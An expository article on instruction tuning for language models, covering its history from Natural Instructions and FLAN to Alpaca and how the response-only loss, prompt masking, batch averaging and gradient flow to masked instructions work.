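# Instruction tuning: the maximum-likelihood loss and its limits

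## What instruction tuning is and where it came from

Instruction tuning is a stage in training large language models. It takes a model that can already continue text and trains it further on examples of many tasks, each pairing an instruction in ordinary language with a response. After this stage, the model tends to carry out requests, including kinds of tasks its training examples did not cover.

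### Models that continue text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer might split "The house is old." into five tokens, four words and the full stop. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gives "old" a probability of 0.25 after "The house is", the log-probability of "old" is the natural logarithm of 0.25, which is −1.39. Logarithms are useful because the probability of a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, and logarithms turn that into a sum. Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25 have a joint probability of 0.125, and their log-probabilities, −0.69 and −1.39, add up to −2.08.

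The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. For language models it is usually the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the log-probability of the token that came next. In the example the loss is 1.39. It would be 0.69 if the model had given "old" a probability of 0.5, and zero if the probability had been 1. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. If the gradient for one weight is −0.2, raising that weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.002, so the next training step raises the weight. Each step adjusts all the weights together.

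Pretraining repeats such steps over an enormous body of general text to produce a base model. The model learns to continue text, and on the web a request is not always followed by its answer. Given the line "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model may well produce "Give me a recipe for cake", as though it were extending a list. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers this example as an illustration rather than a recorded output. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) includes a recorded output from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion weights. Asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, the model continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

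Lack of ability is only part of the trouble. Users of base models learned to arrange the prompt so that the answer they wanted was its natural continuation, often by putting a few solved examples before the real question ("few-shot" prompting; "zero-shot" means no examples). BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with a reference translation. On German-to-English translation, LaMDA-PT scored 20.8 BLEU without examples and 36.8 with five, so it already had most of the skill, but a bare request did not bring it out.

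### The three parts of an example

Two things define instruction tuning. One is the data: many tasks, each described in words. The other is the objective, which is to predict the response given everything that comes before it. A translation example has three parts:

- the instruction, *s*: "Translate the sentence from German to English"
- the input, *x*: "Das Haus ist alt."
- the response, *y*: "The house is old."

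The instruction is the task description, the input is the material to work on, and the response (or target) is the text the model learns to produce. The prompt is everything before the response, including any markers a template adds. During training, the model is given the prompt and predicts the response token by token. Usually only the response tokens count toward the loss.

The order of *s* and *x* varies. In some of Wei and colleagues' translation prompts, the sentence comes before the request. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-Instruct* that the division between instruction and input is also partly a matter of taste. "Write an essay about school safety" can stand as an instruction with no input, or it can become "write an essay about the following topic" with "school safety" as the input. They therefore allowed *x* to be empty, and about 44 percent of the examples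 they generated with GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, had no input (35,878 of 82,439). *REFINE-AF* (2025) later generated data in a similar way with three different models, and the share of empty inputs ranged from 43 to 59 percent.

Chat data usually doesn't separate *s* from *x*. The template that Hewitt and colleagues describe has one slot for the user's text and one for the response, so a German sentence and the request to translate it would both go in the first slot. The distinction is still useful for analysis, because the instruction determines that the response should be an English translation, rather than a French one or a comment on the house, while the German sentence determines what that translation has to mean.

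### From Natural Instructions to synthetic data

The idea of one model for many language tasks is older than instruction tuning, but until about 2021 researchers mostly tested such models on the tasks the models were trained on. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, asked whether a model could do a new task from its description. They took their descriptions from the detailed guidelines that dataset makers write for the crowd workers who produce the examples. Their collection, Natural Instructions, drew on nine such datasets and contained 61 tasks with 193,000 input-output pairs.

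They then trained BART, a small model with 140 million weights, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. Without instructions it scored 13 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference text. With full instructions it scored 32. A one-sentence command plus a definition of the task already reached 30, so most of the gain did not depend on the worked examples in the full instructions. Training on more tasks helped only the models that were given instructions. Models trained separately on each test task averaged 66, so instructions closed only part of the gap with task-specific training.

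Wei and colleagues applied the idea to a much larger model. They gathered 62 existing datasets, sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task, and wrote ten templates for each dataset that phrased its examples as natural requests. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a movie review when the original task was to judge one. They trained LaMDA-PT on the mixture and named the result FLAN. To test generalization, they counted a dataset as unseen only if the training data contained nothing from any cluster it belonged to, so they trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out.

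FLAN beat the larger GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 20 of 25 datasets when the prompts contained no solved examples. This count slightly overstates FLAN's advantage because it uses the template that did best on a development set for each dataset. The comparison with FLAN's own base model is more informative. On German-to-English translation, with all translation data left out of the tuning, the score rose from 20.8 to 38.9, averaged over templates. The prompts differed, since the base model responded poorly to FLAN's requests and Wei and colleagues gave it GPT-3's prompts instead. But the base model scored 36.8 when given five examples, which is close to FLAN's 38.9. Tuning on other tasks seems to have mainly helped the model use an existing skill on request, rather than teaching it German.

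FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense reasoning and pronoun resolution tasks that ask for the ending of a sentence or paragraph. This is to be expected, since a base model already completes sentences and an instruction to do so adds little. More surprisingly, tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. But BART, a far smaller model with a different architecture, had gained from instructions on different tasks, so the threshold is probably not general.

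Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, ran a similar experiment at almost the same time. They collected prompts in varied styles from 36 outside contributors in eight countries. They left four types of task out of training, and their 11-billion-weight model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from those types. T0's encoder reads the prompt, and a separate decoder writes the response. They write that the model is "never trained to generate the input", meaning the whole prompt, including the instruction. Restricting the loss to the response was therefore part of instruction tuning from early on.

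All three projects reused academic datasets, and people who use a language model seldom ask for what those datasets contain. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had access to prompts from OpenAI's customers. About 46 percent of these prompts asked for open-ended writing, and under 4 percent were classification tasks. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write good responses to such prompts, and used them to train InstructGPT, a model built on GPT-3. The supervised part of the training used about 13,000 prompts. They also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections and compared the results with the model tuned on contractors' responses. Human raters preferred the FLAN model's outputs only 30 percent of the time and the T0 model's only 27 percent. The comparison was not neutral, because the raters judged prompts of the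 kind the contractors had worked on, but these were also the prompts that real users sent.

Paying people to write responses is expensive, so researchers next had models write them. Wang and colleagues started with 175 handwritten tasks and prompted GPT-3 to generate new instructions, then matching inputs and responses. After filtering, they had about 52,000 instructions. In a sample of 200 examples, only 54 percent were valid in every part. Tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its ROUGE-L score on a benchmark of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, just short of the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Part of the gain came from the low starting point, since the untuned GPT-3 tended to produce repetitive text and fail to stop.

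Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, made the recipe cheap. They used a stronger model, text-davinci-003 from the InstructGPT line, to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500. Tuning LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, took three hours and less than $100 of computing. In a small blind comparison judged by five of the student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. Taori and colleagues also noticed that Alpaca's answers were short, like those of text-davinci-003. A model tuned this way also picks up the style of the responses it is trained on.

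Since then, some instruction-tuning datasets have grown larger and others smaller. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) contrasts Flan V2, which has more than a million examples, with LIMA, which has about a thousand carefully chosen ones. The argument for the small set is that a base model acquires nearly all its abilities in pretraining and needs only to learn the style of a helpful answer. The FLAN translation result fits that view but does not settle the question, since Hewitt and colleagues observe that larger sets tend to give better performance and that some include material that is probably rare in pretraining text, such as written-out chains of reasoning.

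### Its place among the stages of training

Instruction tuning and pretraining share the same basic loss but differ in the text they use and which tokens they score. Pretraining scores every token of general text, with no marked request or response. It also takes much longer. FLAN's tuning took less than 2 percent as many steps as the pretraining before it. The distinction has become less clear because some developers now include instruction data in pretraining. Concerned about this, Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any instruction data in its pretraining.

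Fine-tuning on a single task also uses the response loss. A model that only translates German into English needs no *s*, because it has only one task. When the data mixes translation with summaries and questions, the prompt has to indicate which task to do, and in instruction tuning it does so with a sentence in plain language. Single-task tuning and instruction tuning differ more clearly in their data than in the behavior they produce, since Hewitt and colleagues found that a model tuned only on writing poems also began to answer other kinds of request.

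Instruction tuning differs more from training on preferences or rewards. In instruction tuning, someone supplies the response and the model learns to make that text more probable. Nobody grades the model's own outputs. InstructGPT's training added this grading in two further steps. Contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its outputs received higher predicted rewards. Human raters preferred the finished InstructGPT to the model with supervised tuning alone 73 percent of the time, so the later steps contributed much of what people noticed in it.

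Shi (2025) still describes that order as standard: pretraining, then supervised tuning on responses, then preference training. Preference training starts from the supervised-tuned model and keeps a fixed copy of it as a reference, from which the new model should not stray too far. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip the reward model and train on pairs of better and worse responses, raising the probability of the better one relative to the worse. A known flaw is that both probabilities can fall, as long as the probability of the worse response falls faster. Shi reports that developers commonly guard against this by adding the negative log-likelihood of the better response, which is the instruction-tuning objective, to the preference loss.

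## How the loss is computed over instruction, input and response

To compute this objective, a training program has to turn three pieces of text into a single number. The following example is short enough to follow token by token:

- the instruction, *s*: "Answer the question in at most three words"
- the input, *x*: "Which bird lays its eggs in the nests of other birds?"
- the response, *y*: "The common cuckoo"

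### From three texts to one sequence

The program first puts the texts into a template. A chat template surrounds each message with markers that show where it begins and ends and whether the user or the assistant (the role the model plays) is speaking. Instruction and input usually go into the user's turn together. Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023), who built the Arabic and English model described in *Jais and Jais-chat*, explain that the markers are there so the model can tell the prompt from the response.

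Template mistakes are hard to notice because the loss can still be computed when the instruction is missing. *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a bug that Hugging Face encountered while tuning its small model SmolLM3. The bug deleted the custom system message, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation, from every training sample. The tuned model then failed to adopt any persona it was given, such as a pirate. Its benchmark scores looked fine and stayed the same after the team fixed the bug.

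The tokenizer then converts the text into a list of numbers, one per token. Suppose each word is one token, as is the question mark. The instruction then has 8 tokens, the input has 12, and the response has 4, including the end marker that the template adds after "cuckoo". The program joins these into one sequence, which has 24 tokens if we ignore the other markers.

The program keeps a list of labels alongside the sequence, which are the tokens the model should predict. It replaces the labels at the 20 prompt positions with −100, a value that PyTorch's loss function skips by default. This is the usual way to implement the loss mask.

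The model processes all 24 tokens in one forward pass. Each position can use only itself and earlier positions, and the output at position 20 (the question mark) predicts the token at position 21 ("The"), so the program has to shift the labels by one place to match. Many libraries do this internally, and Sebastian Raschka warns in a guide to prompt masking that shifting them again by hand can drop the first response token from the loss. He suggests printing one batch before a long run to see which tokens count toward the loss.

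Raschka also warns against confusing the loss mask with an attention mask, which determines what tokens the model can attend to. Under a loss mask, the model still uses the whole prompt to predict the response tokens, and the gradient of their loss passes back through the computation at the prompt positions.

### The response loss

For a response of *T* tokens, the chain rule of probability gives:

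p(y | s, x) = p(y₁ | s, x) × p(y₂ | s, x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | s, x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

The loss is minus the logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term per response token:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | s, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) write the loss this way in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, with instruction and input joined into one sequence. In *CommonIT*, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024) keep *s* and *x* separate and sum the log-probabilities over the whole dataset. Training then adjusts the weights to make the given responses jointly as probable as possible, which is maximum-likelihood estimation.

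Applied to the whole sequence, the chain rule also shows what the mask removes:

log p(s, x, y) = log p(s) + log p(x | s) + log p(y | s, x)

The pretraining loss would include all three terms. The response-only loss keeps only the last, which is conditioned on *s* and *x*. Its value depends on the instruction and the question, but making either of them more probable does not in itself lower the loss.

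With some invented probabilities, the cuckoo example looks like this:

| Token to predict | Probability | Loss in nats | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompt tokens | 0.135 each | 2.00 each | no |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.69 | yes |
| "common" | 0.80 | 0.22 | yes |
| "cuckoo" | 0.90 | 0.11 | yes |
| end marker | 0.25 | 1.39 | yes |

The probabilities of the four response tokens multiply to 0.09, so the response loss is −ln 0.09 = 2.41 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms), or 0.60 per token. If the prompt tokens counted too, they would add 40 nats, and the response would supply less than 6 percent of the total. Its share of the loss is only a rough guide to its share of the gradient, but the imbalance is large.

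### Teacher forcing and the end marker

One forward pass can score the whole response because the correct response is already in the sequence. When the model predicts "common", the preceding token is "The", even if the model would have sampled a different token. This is called teacher forcing. In the example, the model gives "The" a probability of 0.5, so it would begin differently half the time when sampling, but those other beginnings never enter the context during training.

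Teacher forcing makes training fast because the model can process a 1,000-token response in one pass, whereas during generation it must produce each token before starting on the next. But with teacher forcing, the model isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes.

The end marker accounts for more than half of the loss in the example. The model gave stopping after "cuckoo" a probability of only 0.25, perhaps because many answers to such a question continue into a full sentence. Training raises that probability. If the mask left out the end marker, the loss would drop to 1.02 nats, and the example would not teach the model to stop after three words. The program ends the response when the model produces this marker, so a model that has not learned to produce it can keep generating text until it reaches a length limit.

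Even with the right mask, the end-of-sequence marker can be missing. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the documentation for supervised fine-tuning in TRL, warns that users of some Qwen base models must set the end-of-sequence token to match the chat template, or responses may not terminate correctly. TRL also truncates every sequence to its first 1,024 tokens by default, so a longer example loses the marker and the last part of its response. If the prompt alone exceeds that limit, no response remains and every label is −100. A batch of only such examples has no tokens to average over, and Raschka notes that some implementations then return an undefined loss. The default limit is low for current data. Examples in SmolLM3's first tuning mixture averaged about 2,100 tokens, and Hugging Face raised the limit to 8,192 or 32,768, depending on the subset.

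### Averaging over a batch

Each training step combines the losses from a batch of examples. Suppose a batch has two responses, one of 10 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0 and one of 90 tokens with a mean loss of 0.5. Their summed losses are 10 and 45. Averaging over all 100 tokens gives 55/100, or 0.55. Averaging the two responses' mean losses gives 0.75.

The two averages lead to different gradients. Averaging by token gives each token a weight of 1/100, so the long response has 90 percent of the total weight. Averaging by example gives each response a weight of 1/2, so a token in the short response has a weight of 1/20, nine times the 1/180 for a token in the long one. Rao and colleagues' batch formula sums the loss within each response and divides by the number of examples, which gives 27.5 here. The scale is different, but the relative weights within the batch are the same as when averaging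 by token.

Averaging by token stays closer to the likelihood, in which every token contributes one term, while averaging by example gives every request equal weight, however long its answer. The two can differ greatly on current data because some responses include thousands of tokens of written-out reasoning. One dataset in SmolLM3's mixture made up about 1 percent of the examples and 11 percent of the tokens, so averaging by example would give it only about 1 percent of the weight. Hugging Face advises balancing a mixture by tokens rather than examples, which makes sense if the loss averages by token.

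*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes using both methods in turn. A single stage of supervised tuning made the model markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output, so the developers split the tuning into two stages. The first averaged the loss over all output tokens in the batch and was meant to build strong reasoning. The second averaged within each conversation first, so that long outputs would not dominate, and performance on the short-output tasks recovered. The change in averaging may not fully explain the recovery, because the second stage also added training data with contexts of 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

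*Emerging Region Retrieval from Next-Token-Prediction* (2026), which trains on generated questions and answers of at most 100 tokens, averages the loss by example for a similar reason. In reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own outputs, the choice of averaging can also affect how long those outputs become. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares two runs that differ only in how they average the loss, one of which drifts toward concise answers and the other toward rambling ones. Supervised tuning has no such feedback loop, since the responses are fixed in advance.

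Averaging the loss over the response tokens in each batch gives each token less weight in batches with more of them, even when the code is correct. Each token has a weight of 1/500 in a batch with 500 response tokens and 1/5,000 in a batch with 5,000. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of speech models, isolates this effect by dividing every batch's summed loss by the same constant. According to the study, ten times the weight in the loss does not mean ten times the change in the model, because the common optimizer AdamW rescales each update using a running record of past gradients.

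The effect matters most when batches group examples by length. Rao and colleagues grouped them this way with LLaMA 7B, and on the FLAN data the average benchmark score rose from 37.8 with ordinary batches to 40.1. Their formula divides by the number of examples, which would keep token weights equal across batches of the same size. If their code used a library's per-token average instead, part of the gain could have come from the extra weight on short responses.

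### The gradient-accumulation error

In 2024 many users discovered that common libraries averaged the loss differently than expected. The cause was gradient accumulation, which imitates a large batch on a machine with too little memory for it. The program splits the batch into mini-batches, computes a gradient for each, and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. This should give the same result as processing the full batch at once.

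The results differed because the libraries averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If the two responses above are in separate mini-batches, this method gives 0.75 instead of 0.55, which is an average by example rather than the average by token the user asked for. With several examples in each mini-batch, the result is a mixture of the two.

Daniel and Michael Han (2024), in *Bugs in LLM Training*, traced the problem to the denominator. They credit Zhaofeng with finding it in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. The Hans, who develop the training library Unsloth, kept the total batch at 16 examples and varied the number of mini-batches they split it into. More splitting always gave a higher training loss. The loss curves matched when they removed the denominator and used the plain sum, which counted against the popular theory that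 rounding errors were the cause. The fix is to count the response tokens in the whole batch beforehand and divide every mini-batch's sum by that count.

The error raised the loss in their runs, but it can also lower it. Their algebra showing an increase assumes that every sequence has the same summed loss, so shorter sequences have a higher loss per token. If the two mean losses in the example are swapped, the faulty method still gives 0.75, but the correct average becomes 0.95.

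The Hans also measured the effect on trained weights, using a small adapter added to the model. The distance from the weights of a full-batch run grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of mini-batches increased, compared with 0.0068 from rounding alone. These distances show that the error changed the models, but they don't measure how much worse the models' answers became.

*Tulu 3* (2024), which presents an openly documented set of instruction-tuned models, reports the same problem and notes that it also arises when several processors each average their own part of a batch. It generally replaces the average with a sum, which has no denominator. On Llama 3.0, a sum with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best among the combinations tested. XTuner's *Loss Function*, the documentation for another training library, describes a "global loss calibration" meant to make the result independent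 of the number of processors and mini-batches.

Transformers now divides by the number of prediction targets across all mini-batches, as Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* explains. A custom loss has to use that count too, or the old behavior returns. A smaller error in the count remained until 2026, when Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* corrected it. The count had included the first token of each sequence, which is never a target because no token precedes it. This made no difference for an ordinary example with a masked prompt, because the mask already excluded that token.

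### Encoder-decoder models, conversations and packed sequences

The mask is necessary only because the prompt and response share one sequence. Encoder-decoder models such as T0 put the prompt in the encoder and the response in the decoder. The labels contain only the response, so the loss formula is the same but there is no prompt to mask. A next-token loss on the prompt would make little sense in such an encoder, since each position can usually attend to later tokens.

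In a conversation, the mask needs a gap for each assistant message being scored. If every assistant message is a good demonstration, the program can score all of them in one pass, treating everything before each message as its prompt. If the earlier turns are there only as background, Raschka recommends scoring just the last answer. When the assistant calls a tool, such as a search engine, the loss includes the call, because the model has to write it, but usually excludes the tool's result. Raschka advises against finding where assistant messages begin by searching the text for the word "assistant", since a message can contain the word too.

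Practice varies on whether the loss includes the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Raschka would normally mask it, because the application inserts it before the model starts to write. Hugging Face's example template for SmolLM3 includes it in the loss. The choice probably matters little, since the marker is the same every time and the model soon learns to predict it.

A larger problem arises with reasoning models such as Qwen3, whose template removes the written-out reasoning from every assistant turn except the last. This saves space when the model is in use, but in training, a loss on all assistant turns would teach the model to answer without reasoning in earlier turns. Hugging Face concluded that training should keep the reasoning in every turn, so it wrote its own template for SmolLM3.

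Packing reduces wasted computation by joining several examples into one long sequence. Without it, the program has to fill the shorter examples in a batch with padding tokens, which never count in the loss but still take processing time. Hugging Face found that packing made training on the SmolLM3 mixture three to five times faster, depending on the batch size. Sahu and colleagues write that they could not pack examples during instruction tuning and padded each one instead. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA packed conversations into sequences of up to 512,000 tokens.

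When several examples are packed into one sequence, the program has to keep them from mixing. It can restrict attention so that each token attends only to tokens in its own example, and it has to join the loss masks at the same boundaries as the texts. To average the loss by example, it also has to track which example each token belongs to, as NVIDIA's second stage did.

Some packing methods cut examples in the middle. When packing is on, TRL's default method fits whole examples together by length and truncates those that are too long, while its "wrapped" option cuts wherever a sequence is full. The rest of a response can then start a new sequence without its prompt, and the model trains on log p(yₜ | the last few response tokens).

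### What training libraries do by default

Research papers usually compute the loss only on the response, but training software does not always do so by default. In version 1.12 of TRL, the default depends on the format of the data. If each example has separate "prompt" and "completion" fields, the loss covers only the completion. If each example is plain text or a single list of messages, a common format for chats, the loss covers every token except padding, including the user's messages. Restricting it to the assistant's messages requires a separate option, which works only if the chat template marks where those messages begin and end. TRL adds these marks automatically for some well-known model families.

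The instruction-tuning example in Hugging Face's documentation leaves that option off, so anyone who copies it for data stored as lists of messages will also train on the user's turns. People who use Transformers without TRL can make the same mistake. In the forum thread *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, a user learns that the standard code for preparing batches masks the padding but leaves the question in the loss.

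EasyDeL also leaves the assistant-only option off by default, and it doesn't pack examples unless the user enables packing. The recipe in Thinking Machines' *Chat SFT*, however, trains on assistant turns only. A report of standard supervised fine-tuning with a named library therefore doesn't necessarily identify the loss, which depends on the data format and two or three settings.

### Reasons for masking the prompt

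The usual argument for the mask is that the user supplies the prompt and the model has to write only the response, so training should improve the response. Hugging Face adds that a model trained on every token learns to complete users' queries instead of concentrating on good answers. The template limits this danger, since the model should write in the user's voice only after a marker that opens the user's turn. Experiments can test whether also training on the prompt helps or harms the answers.

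A second argument for masking the prompt is that a long prompt would otherwise account for most of the loss. In Raschka's example of a 1,000-token prompt with a 50-token response, about 95 percent of the terms in an unmasked loss would come from the prompt. Sahu and colleagues say they masked the prompt so that "short responses are not penalized", presumably meaning that long prompts should not outweigh them. Their English data had 717 million words of prompts and 149 million words of responses, so 83 percent of the text was prompt.

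But the proportion varies greatly between datasets. In the same collection, prompts made up 93 percent of the words in P3, a set of reformatted academic tasks, but only 15 percent in a cleaned version of Alpaca, where short requests have long answers. The argument from proportions is much weaker for data like Alpaca's.

Masking also makes the loss easier to interpret. An unmasked loss includes template text, which is easy to predict, and users' wording, which may not be, so it can fall just because the model has learned the template. But masked and unmasked losses cover different tokens, so comparing them does not show whether a model trained with masking is better than one trained without it. Raschka suggests comparing the two models' responses to unseen instructions.

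According to Raschka, the choice of mask depends on what the model should produce. Computing the loss over the whole sequence is reasonable for further pretraining on documents, or for a dialogue model that has to write both sides of a conversation. Training code can also give prompt tokens a small weight instead of zero.

Saving computation is a weak reason to mask the prompt, because the model has to process the full prompt to predict the response whether or not prompt tokens count toward the loss. TRL's current default skips one step for masked tokens, the final calculation that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This reduces peak training memory, but all the earlier layers still run on every prompt token.

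## Why the instruction receives a weaker learning signal

Training can change how the model processes instructions even when the instruction is masked out of the loss. The size of this change depends largely on how much the instruction affects the correct response, and in some datasets the input alone nearly determines the correct response.

### The error at a scored token

At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient calculation begins with the derivative of the loss with respect to these scores. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that the derivative for a wrong token is its predicted probability, and for the correct token it is the predicted probability minus 1.

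In the cuckoo example, the model gave the end marker a probability of 0.25. The derivative for the end marker is therefore −0.75, and the derivatives for all the other tokens add up to 0.75. A training step raises the score of the end marker and lowers the scores of the other tokens. The derivative is smaller when the model already predicts the correct token well. For "cuckoo", which had a probability of 0.9, it is only −0.1.

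Masked tokens, such as "three" in "at most three words", add no prediction error to the loss. The only prompt position whose output counts toward the loss is the last one, which predicts the first response token. In a chat template, that position usually belongs to the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

### How the gradient reaches masked text

Earlier prompt tokens affect the response only through attention. In each layer, every position has three vectors, a query, a key and a value. A response position *t* compares its query with the keys of all positions up to its own, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights:

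oₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ vᵢ, where αₜᵢ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d)

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors. If *g* is the derivative of the loss with respect to oₜ, the chain rule of calculus gives the derivatives that position *t* sends back to a prompt position *i*:

∂L/∂vᵢ = αₜᵢ g

∂L/∂kᵢ = αₜᵢ [g · (vᵢ − oₜ)] qₜ / √d

The model computes the key and value of "three" from its internal state at that word. The gradient continues into the weights that perform this computation and into the lower layers that produced the state. An error at the end marker can therefore change how the model processes "at most three words", even though the mask excludes those words from the loss. Training can help the model represent the instruction in a way that helps predict the response, without making it better at predicting the instruction itself.

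Both derivatives are proportional to the attention weight, so the signal can be small. If a response position gives "three" a weight of 0.2, the value vector of "three" receives a fifth of *g*. If the weight is 0.001, it receives almost nothing. A model that barely attends to a word therefore gets little gradient to increase that attention.

Descriptions of the response-only loss sometimes leave out the gradient that reaches the instruction through attention. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026), for instance, describes a loss in which "gradients are propagated solely through the response tokens". The errors do start at the response tokens, but the description is wrong because gradients can also propagate through the instruction tokens. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) correctly explain in *EKLAV* that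 a masked token has no direct loss, but later answer tokens attend to it, so the gradient at its position can be nonzero.

Blocking the gradient takes a separate step, because a loss mask does not turn off gradient computation. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Transformers via Token Selection* (2025) describes one method, which divides the positions into two groups and turns off gradient computation for one of them. This saves the memory needed to store that group's intermediate results.

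The equations prove that the path exists, but how much gradient flows along it has to be measured. Katz and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 to give a new answer to short factual prompts, such as "Paris" after "Lionel Messi plays for". The loss counted only the prediction after the last prompt token, so the other prompt tokens were equivalent to masked ones. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one term per position, so its rank, the number of independent directions in it, is at most the number of tokens. In every layer but the last, the rank equaled the number of prompt tokens more than 98.5 percent of the time, which means that nearly every prompt token contributed something to the gradient.

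But most of these contributions were close to zero. In the largest GPT-2 model, the sizable ones came from the words naming the subject, in the early layers, and from the last prompt token, around the second quarter of the layers. Instruction tuning uses longer responses and many examples per step, so the pattern there may differ.

How this signal is spread over the prompt also depends on which response tokens count in the loss. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prompt that states x = 3. The fact matters if the loss covers "x² = 9" in the response, but not if it covers only "2y = 10". The paper's method drops part of the prompt and masks part of the response, estimating each prompt token's value from the attention it receives from the response tokens that count in the loss. Making the two selections together rather than separately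 raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-weight Llama model on the MATH benchmark by 0.34 percentage points when the method kept 90 percent of both the prompt and the response, and by 1.66 points when it kept half. The gains are modest, and attention is only a rough proxy for influence, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

Tuning also appears to change how a model processes its prompt. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion weights on 12 narrow tasks, such as always answering in German or always refusing. They then ran the original model with the keys and values that the tuned model had computed for the prompt. The original model showed many of the tuned behaviors, including answering in German and refusing harmless requests. Running the tuned model with the original model's keys and values mostly removed these behaviors. Skills such as extracting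 records into a structured format mostly did not transfer, and seem to depend on the weights used during generation.

But the changes were concentrated in text that was the same in every training example, such as the system prompt and the template markers. Replacing the keys and values of the user's own words usually added little. This makes sense for a model that should always answer in German, since the user's request doesn't affect which language to use. The experiment locates the learned behavior but doesn't show which term of the loss produced it. Loos and Eberle also found that the tuned model relied less on the prompt's keys and values when they used higher learning rates or trained all the weights.

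### What the model gains by reading the instruction

Even with an open path, the gradient trains the model to use the instruction only if doing so lowers the loss. The log-probability of a response can be split into two parts:

log p(y | s, x) = log p(y | x) + log [p(y | s, x) / p(y | x)]

Here *p* is the distribution the training data comes from. The input term, log p(y | x), measures how predictable the response is from the input alone. The instruction term, the logarithm of the ratio, measures how much more probable the response becomes when the instruction is added. A model can achieve the whole input term without using the instruction, so only the instruction term rewards using it.

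Averaged over the data, the instruction term is the conditional mutual information of *s* and *y* given *x*:

I(s; y | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | s, x)

The entropy H(y | x) is the lowest average loss a model can reach when given only the input, and H(y | s, x) is the lowest it can reach when also given the instruction. Their difference is therefore exactly how much the average loss increases when an otherwise perfect model ignores the instruction. This difference is never negative, so the response-only loss always has a minimum at which the model makes full use of the instruction. However, the reduction in loss from using the instruction can be very small.

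This reward also cannot exceed H(s | x), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the input is known. If the input reveals the instruction, this limit is zero.

### A translation example

Suppose a dataset contains German sentences, each paired with a request to translate it into English (90 percent of requests) or French (10 percent). Nothing in the German sentence indicates which language the user wants.

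A model that ignores the request minimizes its average loss by giving English a probability of 0.9 and French 0.1. Its loss is then −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, on each English example and −ln 0.1, or 2.303 nats, on each French one. The average is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats.

Nearly all of this loss falls on the first word. For "Das Haus ist alt.", the model has to choose between "The" and "La" without knowing which language to translate into. Teacher forcing then puts the correct first word into the context, and "The" is enough to show that the rest should be in English. If the translation begins with a name that is the same in both languages, such as "Berlin", the loss moves to the next word, but the total stays the same.

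Now suppose the response has 30 words and an average loss of 0.8 nats per word, even for a model that reads the request. The total loss is 24 nats, and the 0.325 nats added by ignoring the request are about 1.4 percent of that. On a training curve, the average loss would rise from 0.80 to 0.81 nats per word. The effect on behavior is much larger. A model that ignores the request and samples its first word would use the wrong language for 90 percent of the French requests and 10 percent of the English ones, or 18 percent of all requests.

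If every German sentence in the dataset is translated into English, a model can reach the minimum loss while ignoring the instruction. On this data, a model that follows instructions and one that always translates German into English can have the same loss.

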